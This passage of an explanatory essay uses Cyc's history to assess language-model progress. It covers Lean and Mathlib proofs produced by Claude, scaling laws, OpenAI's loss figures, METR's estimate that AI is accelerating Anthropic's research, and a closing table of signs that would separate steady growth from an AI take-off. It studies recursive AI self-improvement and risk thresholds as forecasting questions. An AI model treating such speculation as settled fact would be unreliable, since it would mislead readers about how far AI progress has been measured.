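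There is much less evidence that explicit knowledge is more reliable. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that Cyc's long chains of reasoning can lead to false conclusions, and Cycorp has published no error rates to compare with those of language models. A record of the reasoning does make mistakes easier to find and fix. When Cyc concluded that a melted statue was still a statue, someone could trace the steps to see which rule was missing. That is an advantage in medicine or law, but it helps only after someone suspects that the answer is wrong.

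### Mathlib and the proofs of 2026

The combination that Lenat and Marcus wanted exists in mathematics, although without Cyc. Language models write proofs, Lean checks them, and both rely on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have been building since 2017. Mathlib is a hand-built knowledge base whose entries experts review, but each of its theorems also has a formal proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

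Mathlib reached two million lines on October 28, 2025, according to van Doorn's *2 million* (2025). Taylor wrote in November 2026 that it had over two million lines and covered most undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of what graduate students learn. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* counts 107,386 definitions, 220,675 theorems and 588 contributors. The definitions and theorems together number about one percent of Cyc's 30 million assertions, though a theorem and an assertion are hardly the same unit.

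In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how a team of Claude agents divided the proof into smaller statements, checked whether each other's statements were true, and then proved them. People wrote nothing in Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents finished in eleven days, with 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines of code. They built on Mathlib and on two smaller projects that mathematicians had started.

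In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, far too much for anyone to read line by line. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they confirmed it within about a day:

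- They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, where experts had already examined it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separately written programs checked the proof itself. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

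These precautions were worthwhile because earlier in the year Lean's developers had dealt with a bug that could have let a false proof through. The precautions let people be sure of the result after reading only a small, well-tested part of the code, which Mathlib supplied.

Where Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions, a computer-checked proof is harder to trust. The company Axiom had its system prove the classification of finite simple groups, which mathematicians had proved over thousands of pages. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were correct was that the theorem could be proved, since a mistake in them would probably have made it false.

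The Riemann proof also shows that a complete record of reasons can exist without an explanation that a person can follow, though Lenat and Marcus treated the two together. Anyone can trace each step back to the axioms, but Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that Alpöge released only the code and a four-page note, with no paper. Cyc had a milder form of this problem in the Halo pilot, when it explained chemistry answers in 16 pages.

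### Whether a larger library speeds its own growth

Mathlib might seem to be the self-reinforcing knowledge base that Lenat and Feigenbaum predicted. According to the Simons Foundation article, once someone adds a result, everyone can use it, so Lean becomes easier and faster to work with as more people contribute. Claude could hardly have proved Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days if it had also needed to build up undergraduate algebra.

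But the rapid progress of 2026 did not come from a larger library. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory that helped build the platform Claude used, described the Fermat proof as more than five times the size of Mathlib. Mathlib therefore had fewer than about 2.7 million lines in September, at most a third more than the previous October. In roughly the same period, language models improved a great deal, and translating a research paper went from a specialist's project to something a newcomer could manage with an AI subscription.

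The Fermat project did speed up. The running total was about 2,100 theorems on the second day, more than 10,000 on the sixth and 29,511 at the end, so the daily rate roughly doubled in the second half. Perhaps each new theorem made later ones easier. The agents may also have been faster because they had finished most of the planning, or because they could do more of the remaining work in parallel.

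Because Mathlib's whole history is public, researchers could test whether a larger library speeds up its own growth. They could give one language model the same theorems to prove with the 2019, 2022 and 2026 versions of the library, and record the time and computation it used. If a larger library does speed up its own growth, the model should need less of both with each version, even for theorems in areas where contributors had added little.

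For now, people control how fast Mathlib grows. Anthropic says the Fermat code is not yet in a form that Mathlib would accept. The code has five or six times as many lines as Mathlib, but Buzzard reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that it took nearly 20 times as long to compile. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) describes a team that was already translating results about packing spheres in higher dimensions when it received AI-written proofs of them. Cleaning up the code was more trouble than it was worth, so the team threw it away and wrote its own, with a lot of help from AI.

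Avigad and colleagues argue that a formal proof has little value if nobody uses it. They want a much larger library that both people and AI systems can build on. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) likewise recommends that subject experts guide how reusable libraries are built. With Lean, checking a machine's proof takes almost no effort. The remaining work is deciding which definitions are general enough to keep, and Tau Ceti will be a good test of whether AI systems can do that too.

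This arrangement will be hard to copy for common sense. A theorem follows from definitions and axioms, so a program can check it without information about the world. No such check exists for "people smile when something makes them happy", so a person or another learned system would have to judge whether it is true.

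## What the record tells a forecaster of learned systems

Forecasters of language models can use Cyc's history to support opposite conclusions. Some expect learned systems to level off because an earlier promise about scale came to nothing. Others find the history encouraging because Cyc relied on hand-entered knowledge, while language models rely mostly on computation. The history may be of little use to either side if what builders enlarge in the two kinds of system is too different to compare.

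### Why one failure is weak evidence of a plateau

Lenat expected a qualitative change in capability once Cyc's knowledge base was large enough, and it didn't happen. This supports a similar forecast for language models only if they have the same problem, and much of what held Cyc back doesn't apply to them. People had to enter Cyc's knowledge by hand, and programmers had to keep adding reasoning modules so that the system could use it.

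Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50 percent chance that learned systems will soon level off. She thinks Cyc had a 95 percent chance of failing if they will, because scale would then generally disappoint, and an 80 percent chance if they won't, because entering knowledge by hand is so slow. Learning that Cyc failed should then raise her estimate from 50 to 54 percent. These figures are invented, but a much larger change would require her to believe that Cyc would probably have succeeded if scale worked at all.

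Language models became far more capable as their builders used more text and computation, so "scaling claims in AI fail" is also a poor summary of the record.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use a lot of computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin". He wrote that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a field into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and more general methods overtook the programs by using far more computation. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

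Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. A team's computers hardly change during a single research project, so adding knowledge looks like the best way to improve. Over a slightly longer period, much more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform methods that rely on added knowledge.

The essay doesn't discuss Cyc, but Cyc fits the pattern well except for its theorem prover, a general method that kept timing out even as computers became enormously faster. If three rules apply at every step, a computer ten times as fast can search only about two steps deeper in the same time. Cyc's narrow, hand-written modules worked better.

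The lesson therefore applies only to methods that keep improving at a useful rate as computation grows, and it is hard to know in advance which ones will. DeLong (2025) reprints the essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* and similarly asks what range of problems it covers.

Sutton himself doubts that language models are a clear example. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they use massive computation but also incorporate a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually. If he is right, language models could turn out to be another case of researchers relying too much on what people know.

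Later progress has partly supported his view. After pretraining a model to predict text, developers now use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. But people still write many of those tasks.

### What grows in each kind of system

| | Cyc | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What builders add | Assertions | Computation, text, model size and practice tasks |
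| Cost of adding more | About 8 minutes of paid work per assertion, on average | Falls as hardware and training methods improve, except for work by specialists |
| Who does most of the work | Paid staff | Computers, using text that people mostly wrote for other purposes |
| Measured link between size and performance | None published | Prediction error falls along a measured curve |
| Public tests | A chemistry exam, but no published scores on Winograd schemas | Many, though models soon outgrow them |
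| Outside checks | Cycorp withdrew its free and research versions | Anyone with the hardware can test downloadable models, but companies keep much of their data private |

These differences make Cyc a poor guide to how fast language models will improve. Its costs rose with the number of statements people had to write, while a developer can train a larger model without hiring a proportionally larger staff. A developer can also train several small models and measure how much extra computation helps before paying for a large one.

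The contrast is weaker in how well outsiders can check the results. Ivanov tested 19 models that anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, and published the code. Outsiders can't run the same tests on OpenAI's or Anthropic's unreleased models. The two companies also measure prediction error on different private data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their error curves but not the heights.

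### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a learned system's prediction error to its size, data or computation. The usual measure of error is the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate it. Given part of a text, the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, averaged over every token in the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25 percent would have a loss of 1.39. At 50 percent, its loss would be 0.69.

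In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that loss falls roughly in proportion to

*C*^(−0.05)

where *C* is the computation used in training, as long as the developer chooses a suitable model size and amount of text. With ten times the computation, the loss is about 11 percent lower. To halve it, a developer needs about a million times as much.

This formula has no threshold. The return on each added unit of computation falls from the start, whereas Lenat and Feigenbaum's curve steepens early on. Developers made fast progress by multiplying the computation and improving their methods.

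Researchers have tested such formulas in ways that nobody could test Lenat's curve. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Outsiders have also found mistakes in the formulas. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Two years later, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed DeepMind's data from a published chart and found that one of DeepMind's formulas fitted the data badly.

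A loss forecast doesn't by itself predict particular abilities. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on one kind of calculation. If a model goes from giving the right answer a 10 percent probability on those tokens to giving it 90 percent, its average loss falls by only 0.002, even though the model has gone from useless to fairly reliable for someone who needs that calculation.

Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between loss and capability. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines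 results from many tests.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Someone who knew only the losses would have ranked GPT-4.5 first and the others equal. Ivanov found a similar effect in the downloadable models. Among models with the same loss, scores on the index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best scores overall.

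*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post in which Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The disputed leaps in language models' capabilities are hard to forecast for this reason.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on OpenAI's own code that had been kept out of training (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the typical probability the models gave to the right token was 37, 40 and 47 percent, respectively.

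Most of that improvement came very recently. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This is a serious problem for anyone who used the earlier numbers to predict a plateau. Mowshowitz points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A forecaster looking only at loss in late 2025 could reasonably have concluded that pretraining had stopped working. But the models' abilities had kept improving through reinforcement learning, and pretraining later started improving again too.

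The bend is weaker evidence that AI has begun to accelerate its own progress. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a simpler explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems. Two years of ordinary research would then have reached its models at once. Loss fell by an average of roughly 0.06 a year from GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to the 0.76 model in 2026, which is consistent with this explanation. A long delay followed by catching up could produce both the flat part and the steep part.

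The measurement may also be misleading. The held-out data are limited, and OpenAI's newer models divide text into tokens differently from its older ones, which can change the loss per token. Recent models may also have trained on more code, which would improve their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov found similar results for code and ordinary web text, which suggests that this last problem is minor, at least for downloadable models.

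Broader measures of ability don't show the same bend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have hypothesized that models differ in how well they use long sequences of output tokens, such as written-out reasoning. Loss measures one token at a time, so it would not capture this difference. This possibility is another reason not to treat a sevenfold change in loss as a sevenfold change in progress.

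### AI that speeds up AI research

The closest current counterpart to Lenat and Feigenbaum's crossover is the claim that AI systems now help their developers build better AI systems. The most detailed study of this claim is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data.

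Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on its capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computation wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

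A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computation. If computation grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
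3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more. Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which is close to tenfold. But METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Tenfold is also demanding, because it means AI has removed nine-tenths of the time the work used to take. The remaining tenth limits any further gain until AI can do that part too.

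Large-scale reinforcement learning is a rival explanation that doesn't require feedback from AI. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, observes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. For both companies, progress looks roughly linear before and after a single speedup. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused OpenAI's speedup, it may have caused Anthropic's too, a year later.

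METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It attributes most of the current pace to AI, but Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't decide between the two accounts from the published data. They still have more information than they had about Cyc, because METR saw the redacted evidence, while Cycorp's private testers never published their evidence.

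Even if AI has doubled the pace, progress may not keep accelerating. Suppose each doubling of capability doubles the amount of research AI can do, and the next doubling takes *x* times as much research as the last. The time between doublings then changes by a factor of *x*/2. The table gives the months needed for each doubling if the first takes a year.

| *x* | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
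| 1.5 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 41 |

AI contributes to research in every row, but progress accelerates only in the top row. The rows are identical for the first year, much as the growth curves in the earlier model of a knowledge base were nearly identical at first.

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, approaches the same question by dividing the feedback into three stages. Better AI has to provide more research labor, that labor has to increase total research effort despite a limited supply of computers, and the added effort has to produce better AI. He thinks METR's results are strong evidence that AI now provides much more labor. They also rule out the view that a shortage of computers would cancel the benefit immediately, though a shortage could still slow progress later. He concludes that the outcome "could go either way".

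### The return of hand-made material

Reinforcement learning has brought back some of the old bottleneck. To train a model to prepare a tax return or debug a program, someone has to write the task, collect the files it needs, and provide a way to score the result. In 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank example answers for the models that preceded ChatGPT. By October 2025, Mercor, a company that recruits specialists to produce such material, said it was paying these specialists more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of about $85 an hour.

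At that rate, Mercor alone was buying roughly 18,000 hours of work a day. Cyc took about 2,000 person-years, or four million hours. Mercor's specialists would work that many hours in under eight months, so hand entry didn't disappear from AI.

However, a hand-written rule in Cyc contributed what the engine could derive from it, whereas a training task lets a model make thousands of attempts and learn methods that nobody wrote down, which may then help with other tasks. A specialist also only has to recognize a good answer, not explain how she judges one, so training this way avoids part of Dreyfus's objection about skill.

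The main uncertainty is how far the benefits spread. The research group Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of ability and found none in the one based on a test called WeirdML V2. Models in that test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this may be because recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions.

If this explanation is right, some of the recent acceleration depends on people choosing what to train. That would be a mild version of XCON's problem. XCON gained new abilities only when people entered the rules for them, whereas scores on WeirdML still rose steadily.

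### Learning from how Cyc's forecasts failed

Cyc's history is a more useful guide to forecasting than to technology. Lenat's expected date kept moving, and he was not unusual in this. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 16 to 25 years after the prediction, and Armstrong and Sotala found no clear difference between experts and others. A predicted date that stays about the same number of years away carries little information, however well the forecaster knows the field.

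AI forecasts have sometimes been too optimistic and sometimes far too cautious. In 2016, Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the history for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He placed the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973, and thought that people commonly exaggerate how extreme it was. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score AI would achieve on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters expected about 13 percent, and the actual score was 50 percent.

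Lenat's team also tended to measure progress by what they had put in. A forecaster who counts computation can make the same mistake. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, far below outside estimates. Better methods had contributed more than outsiders supposed. Loss is a better measure because it reflects how well a model performs, but a model's usefulness can change a great deal while its loss stays the same.

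Cyc's later forecasts also lacked a test they could clearly fail, and some of OpenAI's have the same weakness. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could "conceivably" arrive as soon as 2027, a claim that would not be wrong even if none came. He also expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss can be checked, and at METR's recent rate a developer would reach that range five or six months after reaching 0.76. But the rest of the forecast cannot be checked until "transformative" is defined.

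Anthropic did better by defining "dramatic acceleration" in advance. As Cotra describes it, overall progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Even so, in November 2026 Anthropic said it might imminently meet this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed a separate early-warning threshold. Defining a threshold in advance limits such disputes but settles them only if outsiders can see the measurements.

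### Signs of take-off

In a take-off, progress would keep accelerating because AI does more and more of the research. Steady growth could still be fast. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. These measurements would help distinguish a take-off from steady growth.

| Measurement | Steady growth | Take-off |
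|---|---|---|
| Progress without faster growth in computation | A single bend, then a straight line | A line that keeps getting steeper |
| Human research time per unit of progress | Levels off | Keeps falling |
| Abilities nobody trained for directly | Lag behind the rest | Accelerate too |
| Effect of withholding AI from some research projects | About the same each year | Larger each year |

Companies could run the last comparison by choosing projects at random. This would be expensive, but it would separate AI's contribution from other causes, which METR's comparison over time can't do cleanly.

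Progress in methods is hard to measure separately from the effect of added computation, because some methods work much better in large models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson imagines a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A company that tested the method only on large runs would credit its researchers with a fourfold gain, although most of that gain depended on having more computers. AI research would then look more self-sustaining than it is. Davidson guesses that the error is small in practice, and asks companies to publish the data needed to check.

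A straight line could also be misleading. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. If a model already passes nearly every task in a test, its score has little room to rise, so the curve will flatten even if the model's abilities are increasing rapidly.
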